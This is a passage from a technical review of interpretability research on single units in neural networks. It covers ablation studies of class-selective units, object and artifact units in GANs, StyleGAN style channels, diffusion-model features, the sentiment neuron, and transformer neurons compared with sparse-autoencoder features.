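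This last result follows partly from the method, because an attack searches for changes that affect the scores of two labels, and the researchers chose these units for their effect on the same scores. The changes in the individual units are more informative, because they show that the false label arose along with false signs of bedroom objects. They also show that the units' names have limits, since a unit that matches beds in ordinary photographs can respond strongly to a pattern that nobody would call a bed.

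### The dispute over selective units

Earlier ablations had suggested that units with a clear preference might not matter much. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers one of the network's output labels. Their measure, which Gale and colleagues also tested, is the difference between a unit's mean activity for its preferred class and its mean activity for all the others, divided by the sum of the two. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

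Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and measured how much the error over all classes grew. If the networks relied most on selective units, removing those units should have increased the error most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again increased the error no more than removing other units.

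A unit that carries some information about many classes gets a low selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which captures this information, and got similar results.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which do well on new images depend less on individual units. When they shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network had to memorise them, its accuracy fell faster as they removed units in random order. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead researchers. But they warned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

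Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a single unit. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that matched beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that matched waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 50 points on one class lowers the average by less than 0.14 points.

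For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will tend to look bad even if the losses are random, particularly with only 200 test images per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed single directions, and rotated the layer back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit did, so the concentrated damage is a property of the units, not just an effect of removing something from the layer.

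Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. They appear to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images, which would make the drops look larger. Bau and colleagues' 2020 ablations used separate images for the two steps, so they are better evidence.

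The two groups' results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit lowers overall accuracy less, but found that it lowers accuracy more on the class most affected. A network can depend heavily on a unit to recognize bedrooms and hardly at all for the other 364 classes.

### Class selectivity and concept alignment

Class selectivity depends on the network's labels, whereas concept alignment, which IoU measures, depends on what is in the image. Suppose a unit in a scene classifier responds only to trees, and equally in 183 of the 365 classes. If its mean activity is 1 for its preferred class, it averages 0.5 across the other 364, so its selectivity is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. A unit that responds only to beds, and equally in ten classes, has a selectivity of 0.95. Both units could match their concepts perfectly. A unit that responded only to images of ski resorts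 would have a selectivity of 1, even if no word described the pattern it responded to.

The distinction matters less in object classifiers, where a label such as "dog" is itself a concept. Both of Morcos and colleagues' photograph datasets had object labels. The main evidence for concepts that emerge without labels comes from scene classifiers, where low class selectivity is a poor guide to whether a unit matches an object.

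In 2018, Zhou and colleagues compared concept alignment with class selectivity by removing units. The damage to the worst-hit class was less strongly related to a unit's concept alignment than to its class selectivity, which they took to mean that concept units contribute to many classes. They also tried to predict which class would suffer most when they removed a unit. A formula based on the unit's IoU scores was right for 38.7% of units, and one based on its class selectivity was right for 38.1%. Both did far better than guessing among 365 classes, and they were tested on networks that had not been used to fit them. But the list of concepts included some scenes, which probably made the IoU formula more accurate.

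One result from the 2018 study seems to conflict with the 2020 study. In the 2018 study's AlexNet, removing units with higher IoU scores reduced overall accuracy less, while in the 2020 study's VGG-16, units with higher scores were important to more classes. However, the two studies measured importance differently. A unit can be among the four most important for many classes even if removing it only slightly reduces accuracy on each, and removing it can also improve accuracy on other classes. The networks also differ, so it is unclear how general either result is.

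### Training networks without selective units

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing a unit tests a network whose other units were trained with it present. Ablation can also miss an important function if several units perform it, because the others can make up for the loss of one.

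Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

The mean covers the units of every convolutional layer. A negative α penalises class selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained twenty copies of a network at each setting, from different random starting values. Reducing selectivity did little harm, and sometimes helped:

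| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | about 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest one ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

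The penalty could move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest class selectivity. Stronger penalties generally lowered this maximum too, which indicates that they reduced selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength. This exception matters for the debate about object detectors because Bau and colleagues found most of them in the last layers.

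The experiment shows that image classifiers can reach normal accuracy with much less class selectivity than they usually learn. Ordinary networks may still use their selective units, and the ablation results for particular classes suggest that they do. The experiment also leaves open whether networks need concept units, because the penalty applied to class selectivity rather than to concept selectivity. In a scene classifier, a bed unit would incur a large penalty, but a tree unit would incur a much smaller one.

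### Ablation evidence since 2023

Later work suggests that the role of selective units depends on the layer and on the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They removed increasing numbers of units from each of the network's four main blocks, either at random or starting with the most selective. Random removal did more damage in the first three blocks, but removing the most selective units first did more damage in the last block.

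This helps to reconcile the earlier results, since much of the evidence against selective units came from early layers. The results may also depend on whether units are removed singly or in groups. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed unimportant when single units were removed but useful when many were. Both findings would make sense if several units performed the same function.

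Ranadive and colleagues also asked why early layers have selective units. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell over the next few passes, except in the last block. A strong penalty on selectivity in the first three blocks impaired learning if applied from the start, but had little effect if applied only after the first pass. They concluded that the selective units in the early layers of a finished network are mostly left over from the start of training. They did not penalise the last block, so their experiment does not show whether the network needs selectivity there.

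Freiesleben requires a unit to affect the prediction as well as match a concept, and concludes that single units mostly fail this test. The result for the bed unit partly supports him, because the network still classified most bedrooms correctly without it. But several units may share a concept, and removing them together has much larger effects.

Groups seem to matter even more in transformers. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) reports that masking a single concept has little effect on these models, although the same approach works well for convolutional networks. The study therefore masked many randomly chosen concepts at once and averaged the results over thousands of trials to estimate each concept's importance. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed circuits, which are sets of connected units that together represent a concept. Removing them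 from transformer-based image models lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points.

Disabling selective units can also cause specific recognition problems in networks trained without class labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in such networks, and disabling each group impaired recognition in a different way.

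Results from an audio model are more mixed. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified neurons specific to certain classes of sound and switched them off. For emotional speech, accuracy fell on anger and happiness and changed only slightly on the other emotions. For music, accuracy rose on country and pop, while switching off random neurons had no effect. The study suggests that the model had relied too heavily on the class-specific neurons. A unit can therefore affect accuracy on a class without helping the model to recognise it.

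In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether particular concepts drive units in a ResNet50. They used an image-editing model to remove or alter those concepts in photographs that activated the units. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the matching unit's activity almost to zero, and removing or altering a barometer reduced the activity of another unit. This is better evidence than overlap that the named object drives the unit, although an editing model may also change other parts of the picture, and the method failed in some cases. Determining how the unit affects the label still requires an ablation.

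## Object units in generative adversarial networks

Bau and colleagues looked for object units in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn from photographs without labels, to test whether the units depend on scene labels.

### Learning to draw without labels

The generator in a GAN trains against a second network, the discriminator, which receives both generated images and real photographs and estimates whether each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. The generator learns how to make its images look more real only from a signal passed back through the discriminator, and never receives a photograph as input. A Progressive GAN starts training with very small images and moves to larger ones in stages.

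A generator is a stronger test of emergence than a scene classifier because it is trained without labels. A generator trained on pictures of churches has to draw trees for its output to pass as real, but the task doesn't require individual units to correspond to trees.

Bau and colleagues studied the generator and not the discriminator, which only has to learn what distinguishes real pictures from generated ones.

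### Which layers have object units

In 2018, Bau and colleagues examined all 14 internal convolutional layers of a Progressive GAN trained on living rooms. Units matched almost no types of object in the first layer and the widest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A scene classifier, by contrast, has most of its object detectors in its last convolutional layers, which makes sense because it outputs a label rather than pixels.

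Layer width explains part of this pattern. In this design, the first six layers have 512 units each, so width cannot account for the rise in object units. After layer 6, the number of units halves each time the resolution doubles, down to 32 in layer 14, so the late layers have fewer units that could match anything.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested a kitchen generator with the same concept list and thresholds as the VGG-16 classifier. Layer 5, which has 512 units on a 16-by-16 grid, matched the most object and part classes. They report 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units in this layer. These would total 67 units, or 13% of the layer. However, several units match "oven" and several match "chair", so the figures may instead count concepts, as the classifier's do. In either case, parts outnumber whole objects, whereas the classifier's last convolutional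 layer matched 51 objects and 22 parts. The concept list contains many half-objects, but this cannot explain the difference because both networks were scored against the same list.

A single unit can match objects that look quite different. The dining-room unit for tables matches tables that vary in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and the amount of clutter on them. The concepts also suit the kind of room being generated. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

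Bau and colleagues also examined a bedroom generator at several points during training. The number of object units in layer 4, the number of object classes they matched and their average IoU all rose as training continued, which is evidence that training produced the matches. However, the generator produced low-resolution images early on, and the segmentation network may have labelled those less reliably.

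### Switching units off and on

Bau and colleagues changed units inside the generator and let the later layers finish the image to test whether the units that match trees also help generate them.

The generator's picture is x = f(r), where r is the activity of one layer and f is the rest of the generator. The researchers choose a set of units U and a set of positions P on the layer's grid, and change only the values of those units at those positions. Ablation sets these values to zero, which gives a picture x_a. Insertion sets them to high constants k, which gives x_i. For each unit, k is its average activity at positions where the object is present, weighted toward positions that the object covers more fully.

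The average causal effect of the units U on a concept c is the difference between the two results:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here s_c marks the pixels where the segmentation network detects the concept, and E is the average over random inputs and positions. Bau and colleagues divide s_c by its average in unchanged pictures to compare rare concepts with common ones. For example, if doors normally cover 2% of the tested area, 7% after insertion and 1% after ablation, the effect is (7 − 1) / 2, or 3.

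Objects usually depend on more than one unit, so the researchers need to find the best set. There are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a number α between 0 and 1 that states how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation replaces the layer's activity r with (1 − α)r, and partial insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r. They then search for the values of α that minimise

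−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large values of α, which favours a small set of units, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search has four steps:

1. Start each unit's α in proportion to its IoU with the concept, with the best-matching unit at 1.
2. Draw random pictures and positions. Half of the positions contain the object, and at the other half it is absent but would appear if every unit were set to k.
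3. Adjust α by small steps that reduce the quantity above, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
4. Rank the units by their final α and keep the top 20.

Drawing the positions this way matters for rare objects. Most positions in a church picture are sky, grass or trees, where no choice of units will produce a door, so random positions would provide little information for the search. For the final measurements, Bau and colleagues instead used whole images or positions drawn uniformly.

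### Trees, doors and painting

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a simpler method to choose units for trees. They ranked the units in layer 4 of a church generator by how closely their activations overlapped with trees, measured by intersection over union (IoU), and removed the top 20. Over 10,000 random pictures, this reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. The pictures looked about as realistic as before, and other objects stayed the same. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

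When the tree units were turned off, walls and windows appeared where a tree had stood in front of a building. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed details of the building that the tree then hid. The later layers may instead fill the gap with a plausible wall. The pictures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both imply that the generator handles trees and buildings somewhat separately, since it can leave out a tree and still produce a coherent scene.

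Inserting doors gave less uniform results. In 2018, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator to their high values at a single position. The layer is an 8-by-8 grid, so each position corresponds to a square about 32 pixels wide in the picture. On a building, the change usually produced a door whose size, angle, material and style suited the wall. It worked especially well where there was already a window, and it could enlarge an existing door. In trees or sky, it produced almost nothing. The 2020 study repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures, with units chosen by IoU, and found the same pattern.

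To see where the door disappears, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer. The change grew from layer to layer, peaked at layer 12, and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers can therefore suppress a door that does not fit its surroundings, but Bau and colleagues left open the question of how. The door units are not enough to draw a door by themselves, since their effect also depends on the other 492 units in the layer and on the activity at neighbouring positions.

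Bau and colleagues used this dependence on context in a painting program. The user picks a concept such as "tree", "door" or "dome" and brushes over roughly the area of the picture to change. In that area, the program activates the 20 units that best match the concept, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing, and the generator fills in the details. In one example, the user added a dome to a church and the generator replaced the steeple with it.

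### Objects that resist removal

Some objects are much harder to remove than trees. Bau and colleagues used the optimised sets of 20 units to try to remove objects from 1,000 pictures made by a conference-room generator. They could remove most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The same kind of object can be easy to remove from one type of room and hard to remove from another. Windows mostly vanished from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, the generator replaced windows with similar objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the training photographs leave less choice about including it. A conference room more or less has to have chairs, and most bedrooms have windows.

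A simpler explanation might be that some objects depend on more units than others. The researchers always removed 20 units, but one living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas in a single layer. If chairs also depend on many more than 20 units, most chairs would remain after removing 20, whether or not the generator can produce rooms without chairs. Testing this would require removing larger sets of units until the chairs disappeared, and checking what happened to the rest of the room.

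Unit 314, the window unit in the kitchen generator, shows that the link between a unit and an object can be weak. Bau and colleagues compared 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without. A threshold on the unit's peak activity distinguished the two groups with 78.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But many pictures had large windows even though unit 314 was inactive, so other units can evidently produce windows too.

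### Units behind visual defects

GANs sometimes produce defects called artifacts, such as smears or distorted walls. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each unit in layer 4 and marked the 20 units with the most noticeable artifacts. This took about ten minutes. They then set those units to zero.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception, a standard image classifier, and the activity of one of its last layers is summarised by its mean μ and covariance Σ. With r for real and g for generated,

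FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the two sets are statistically more alike.

| Pictures | FID | Share of human judgements that preferred them to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units removed | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are an important control because they show that removing an arbitrary set of 20 units does not improve the pictures. Bau and colleagues measured FID on 10,000 generated pictures chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units. These pictures are the most likely to have defects, so the average improvement over all pictures would be smaller. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different figures, in which FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11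 and 79.0% of judgements favoured the repaired pictures. The paper does not explain the difference, but the effect is in the same direction and of similar size.

Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they computed an FID from the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Only 10 of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had marked.

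Later work found that artifact units do not account for all defects. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, applied the FID method to a church generator and found that the unit with the fifth-worst score produced pictures that looked natural. They proposed instead to label generated pictures as normal or defective, train a classifier on the labels, and use a heat map of the areas that most influenced it as a rough outline of each defect. They then ranked units by their IoU with these areas.

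Removing the top 20 units on this ranking repaired some defects, such as a false shadow, that the FID method handled less well. Neither method could repair a hole in a church wall or a certain error in texture. When Tousi and colleagues manually selected 15 units connected with the texture error and removed them, the error disappeared. Different defects therefore depend on different groups of units. Removing more units addressed more defects but also damaged the trees and the church. The researchers got better results by reducing the activity of defective units over several early layers instead of setting them to zero in one layer.

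Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, studied single values in the activation maps instead of whole units. They recorded how often each value was above zero across 30,000 random inputs. In StyleGAN2, a later generator trained on faces, defects tended to appear where many rarely active values were above zero. Zeroing the values in three early layers that were active for at most 30% of inputs lowered FID from 48.9 to 29.6, while zeroing random values in those layers raised it to 178.0.

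This repair may also make the pictures more alike. Choi and colleagues found that pictures with few rarely active values looked realistic but lacked variety, while those with many had more unusual features and more defects. When they also removed values active up to half of the time, pictures began to lose individual details. So an "artifact" unit may also help draw legitimate but uncommon things, which would explain why removing more units eventually harms the pictures.

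### From units to style channels

StyleGAN and its successors offer a more direct way to control units. In a Progressive GAN, the random numbers enter at the first layer and affect later layers only through the ones in between. StyleGAN2 first converts the 512 random numbers (a point in a space called Z) into 512 intermediate numbers (a point in a space called W). Each layer uses these to compute one style parameter per unit, which roughly sets how strongly that unit's activation map contributes to the picture. Changing one style parameter is close to changing one unit, although the change applies to the whole picture instead of a chosen position.

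Earlier work had mostly edited pictures in W. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found W more disentangled than Z, but age and eyeglasses still changed together, probably because older people in the training photographs wore glasses more often. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) tested whether the style parameters separate such attributes better. They call the space of all style parameters S, or StyleSpace, and each parameter a channel.

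Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used 40 classifiers to score attributes such as smiling or grey hair, of which 31 were varied enough to use. They then computed three scores, each at most 1. Disentanglement is high if each number in a space captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. Informativeness is how accurately the numbers predict the attributes. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, later repeated the measurement on StyleGAN3:

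| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3 | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3 | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3 | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The StyleGAN3 figures are for a model trained on aligned photographs of faces. W and S predict the attributes about equally well, so the advantage of S lies in how it arranges the information. This advantage does not appear to come from size. S has 9,088 numbers in the largest StyleGAN2 and W has only 512, but Wu and colleagues found that S also scored higher than W+, a version of W that gives each layer its own 512 numbers, for a total of 9,216. S scored 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness. They attribute the difference to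 the fact that each number in W or W+ affects all the units of a layer at once, while each style parameter affects only one.

### Channels that control one region or attribute

Wu and colleagues next looked for channels that affect only one part of the picture. For each of 1,000 pictures, they computed how sensitive every area was to a small change in each channel, and compared the most sensitive area with regions such as hair or mouth. They counted a channel as local if the same region was the best match in most pictures and the second most common best match occurred at most half as often.

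| Training photographs | Local channels | Share of the channels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 of 6,048 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 913 of 5,952 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 421 of 5,376 | 7.8% |

Most local channels were in the middle layers, much like object units in Progressive GANs. Another 3,040 channels in the face generator convert activity into colours, and none of them had a local effect.

Channels with local effects are not always meaningful. Wu and colleagues inspected the channels with the most local effects in each of nine face regions and judged whether changing them did something recognisable, a judgement they describe as subjective. They accepted 62 of the 90 channels ranked in the top ten for their region, and 103 of the 180 in the top twenty. All of the top ten channels for eyebrows passed, but only four of the top ten for ears did.

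They also used example pictures to search for channels that control a given attribute. They ranked channels by how far each one's average value in the examples was from its average in all pictures, relative to how much it varied among the examples, and then checked the top 30 by eye. For 16 of 26 face attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute without obvious side effects, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did so. As few as 10 to 30 example pictures were often enough to find such a channel.

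The 16 attributes do not correspond to 16 separate channels. Black hair and blond hair share one, which presumably darkens hair when adjusted in one direction and lightens it in the other. Fringes ("bangs") have eight channels, each giving a different hairstyle, and some of these also control a receding hairline. The channel for earrings is partly entangled with gender.

The ten attributes without a single-channel control included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Many of these are combinations of other features. For example, Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, so making a face look younger requires changing several at once. Using their other method, they found single channels for two of the ten, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, which the search by example had missed.

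One channel can change a smile, but removing half of the trees from a church picture takes 20 units. The tasks differ because changing a smile alters a mouth that other units already generate, whereas the goal of the tree experiment was to remove an object altogether. Portraits also vary much less than outdoor scenes, and the lower share of local channels for bedrooms suggests that results for faces do not fully apply to other pictures.

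### Later tests of single-channel control

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, found that changing one channel often has too little effect or changes several attributes at once. When they used a single channel to add a goatee, for instance, the beard came out incomplete. They traced this to the channel's activation map, whose most active area covered only part of the region where the beard should grow. A style parameter can make the map stronger or weaker but cannot change its shape.

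Wang and colleagues changed a few channels together and adjusted the previous layer so that the active areas matched the region better, which produced a full goatee. They conclude that an attribute of one region depends on a few units and their style parameters. This is closer to Bau and colleagues' sets of units than to a single control for each attribute.

The StyleGAN3 results support editing in S rather than W. Alaluf and colleagues found that edits in W often changed the background or the person's identity along with the intended feature, while edits in S preserved both much better. This also held for animals and landscapes. Their edits in S used directions that can combine many channels, so the results are stronger evidence for the space as a whole than for single channels.

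Editing a real photograph is harder, because the researcher must first find style parameters that reproduce it. Wu and colleagues found that searching directly in S gave the most accurate copies but the least natural edits. The search can reach combinations of style parameters that the generator would never produce, where changing a single channel no longer has predictable effects. An encoder, a network trained to estimate the parameters from a photograph, gave a better starting point and avoided most of these problems.

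More recent studies have found similar channels in other models, mostly of faces. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) identified single channels in a generator of macaque faces for opening the mouth, eye direction, eye size and the shape of the top of the head, again by visual inspection. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) reports that only a tiny fraction of style channels relate to a given face attribute, and that 20 to 50 examples are enough to find them. *Generative Fields* (2025) found that edits transferring pose and expression from many different photographs to one face depended mainly on the same few of StyleGAN2's 4,928 channels.

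## Units in diffusion models and language models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the usual way to generate images, and language models are now the most widely used generators of all. Researchers have scored individual neurons in language models, removed them, and set their activations to chosen values. But recent work on diffusion models mostly concerns directions in activation space that a second network has learned.

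### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise by estimating the random noise added, in varying amounts, to its training images. To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats the process on the result, often dozens of times. Early diffusion models mostly used U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the image's grid and then enlarge it. *TIDE* (2025) describes the field's later move towards diffusion transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches.

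Diffusion models are harder to dissect than GANs because they generate each picture in repeated steps. A GAN runs once, so each unit has one activation map per picture. A unit in a diffusion model has a separate map for every step, and the finished picture exists only at the end. In principle, the same unit could respond to trees at one step and to the texture of bark at another. Switching the unit off also requires choosing at which steps to do it.

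Emergence is also less surprising in text-to-image diffusion models because they learn from pictures with captions, while the church generator learned from photographs alone. A caption often contains the word "tree", which is more direct information about objects than a scene label provides, although it does not mark where the tree is. A part of such a model that matches trees is therefore weaker evidence of emergence than the tree units in the church GAN.

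### Maps for words and learned directions

The cross-attention layers of diffusion models, where each position in the picture draws on the words of the prompt, produce maps that look like the activation maps of object units. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) cites earlier work that used these layers in U-Net models such as Stable Diffusion to show which areas correspond to a given word. But each map is computed for a word the user typed, so it gives no evidence that any channel has come to match the concept that word names.

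Recent studies mostly use sparse autoencoders to find concepts inside the network. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. Tinaz and colleagues and *TIDE* both justify this choice with the superposition hypothesis. *D-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers and uses the features to steer the images the model generates.

These studies assume that single units are a poor guide to what a network represents, so they do not measure how poor. Counting the channels that match concepts, as was done for Progressive GANs, would show whether the GAN result also holds for these models. The work on learned directions cannot show this, because a direction for "tree" could exist whether or not any single channel matched trees.

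The studies also examine when a concept appears during generation, which researchers cannot do in a model that generates a picture in one step. Tinaz and colleagues follow interpretable concepts over the course of generation because earlier work found that the coarse structure of a picture emerges in the first denoising steps, and that high-level and low-level content develop through different stages. *TIDE* likewise uses autoencoders that take the denoising step into account. If the layout forms early, the timing of an intervention should matter a great deal. For example, suppressing a tree feature near the end might change the leaves but would probably leave a tree-shaped object in place.

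### The sentiment neuron

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, such as a word or a character, from everything before it. This generative training needs no labels because the text itself supplies the right answers. The trained model can write by repeatedly choosing a next piece and adding it to the text.

The best-known interpretable unit in a language model comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads one byte at a time, usually one character in English, and updates its units after each byte. Training consisted of one pass through the 38 billion bytes of text and took about a month on four graphics processors.

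Radford and colleagues then tested whether the units encode sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. They ran labelled reviews through the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to the units' final values. The classifier needed very few labelled examples, and it did better with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Both results would make sense if only a few units mattered. They then looked at how much each unit contributed and found one that corresponds to sentiment.

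On film reviews from the website IMDB, the unit's final values form two clearly separated groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this one number classifies the reviews almost as well as all the units together:

| Method | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Sentiment unit alone | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| A strong supervised method based on short word sequences | 91.87% |
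| Best earlier result | 94.09% |

The unit is easier to use than the airplane unit in the VGG-16 scene classifier, partly because about half of IMDB reviews are positive, while airplanes are rare in ImageNet.

The accuracy figures show that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is available. They do not establish Radford and colleagues' inference that this unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains, because the other units might contain much of the same information. Testing this would require removing the sentiment unit and fitting the classifier again.

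The network had no sentiment labels in training, but Radford and colleagues deliberately trained it on product reviews, which were close to the task they planned to test. This made sentiment useful to learn, because a reviewer's opinion affects many of the words that follow, and a model that tracks it will predict them better. The network as a whole did less well outside product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that product reviews lack details that matter in Yelp reviews, such as hospitality and atmosphere.

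The unit also affects the text the network generates. Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 to generate positive reviews and at −1 to generate negative ones, although the negative reviews sometimes contained a positive sentence. They presented random samples as evidence and did not report a measured success rate. Others adopted the method, and *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes it as a way to control the sentiment of machine-written reviews.

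Setting the value of one unit changed the tone of an entire review, whereas trees in the church GAN depended on more than 20 units. A single unit may be able to represent sentiment more easily than trees because sentiment varies along one scale and applies to the whole text. But Radford and colleagues describe only one such unit out of 4,096.

### Two kinds of unit in a transformer

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Some of these results come from a block of fully connected units called an MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. In simplified form, the block computes

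h = σ(W₁r),  m = W₂h

where r is what the block reads from the residual stream, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The hidden activations h are usually several times as numerous as the outputs m, which the block adds to the stream.

Researchers have used the word "neuron" for the entries of both h and m, but the two behave differently. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of h separately, which favors using those entries individually, while no comparable operation acts on the entries of m.

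### Scoring units against learned features

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own units with sparse-autoencoder features on the same tests. Most of its results for text come from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model with 270 million parameters. The model's own units were the outputs m of one MLP block, and the autoencoders had about 25 times as many features as the block has outputs.

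In the main test, AutoInterp, a language model writes a short explanation of a unit from passages that activate it. The score measures how well the explanation predicts whether the unit is active in new passages. In the standard version, a unit counts as active if its activation exceeds 1% of its highest observed value.

A second test, called Intruder, does not require an explanation of the unit. A language model receives four passages that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

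For layer 13 of the model, Bağcı and colleagues report these scores:

| Units or features | AutoInterp | Intruder | Variance reproduced | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs | 63.4 | 20.5 | 100% | 0 |
| GemmaScope2 autoencoder, version A | 80.2 | 32.1 | 80.6% | 0.12 |
| GemmaScope2 autoencoder, version B | 76.3 | 28.7 | 85.2% | 0.11 |
| GemmaScope2 autoencoder, version C | 73.3 | 26.3 | 88.7% | 0.09 |
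| BatchTopK autoencoder | 81.8 | 28.9 | 92.6% | 0.13 |
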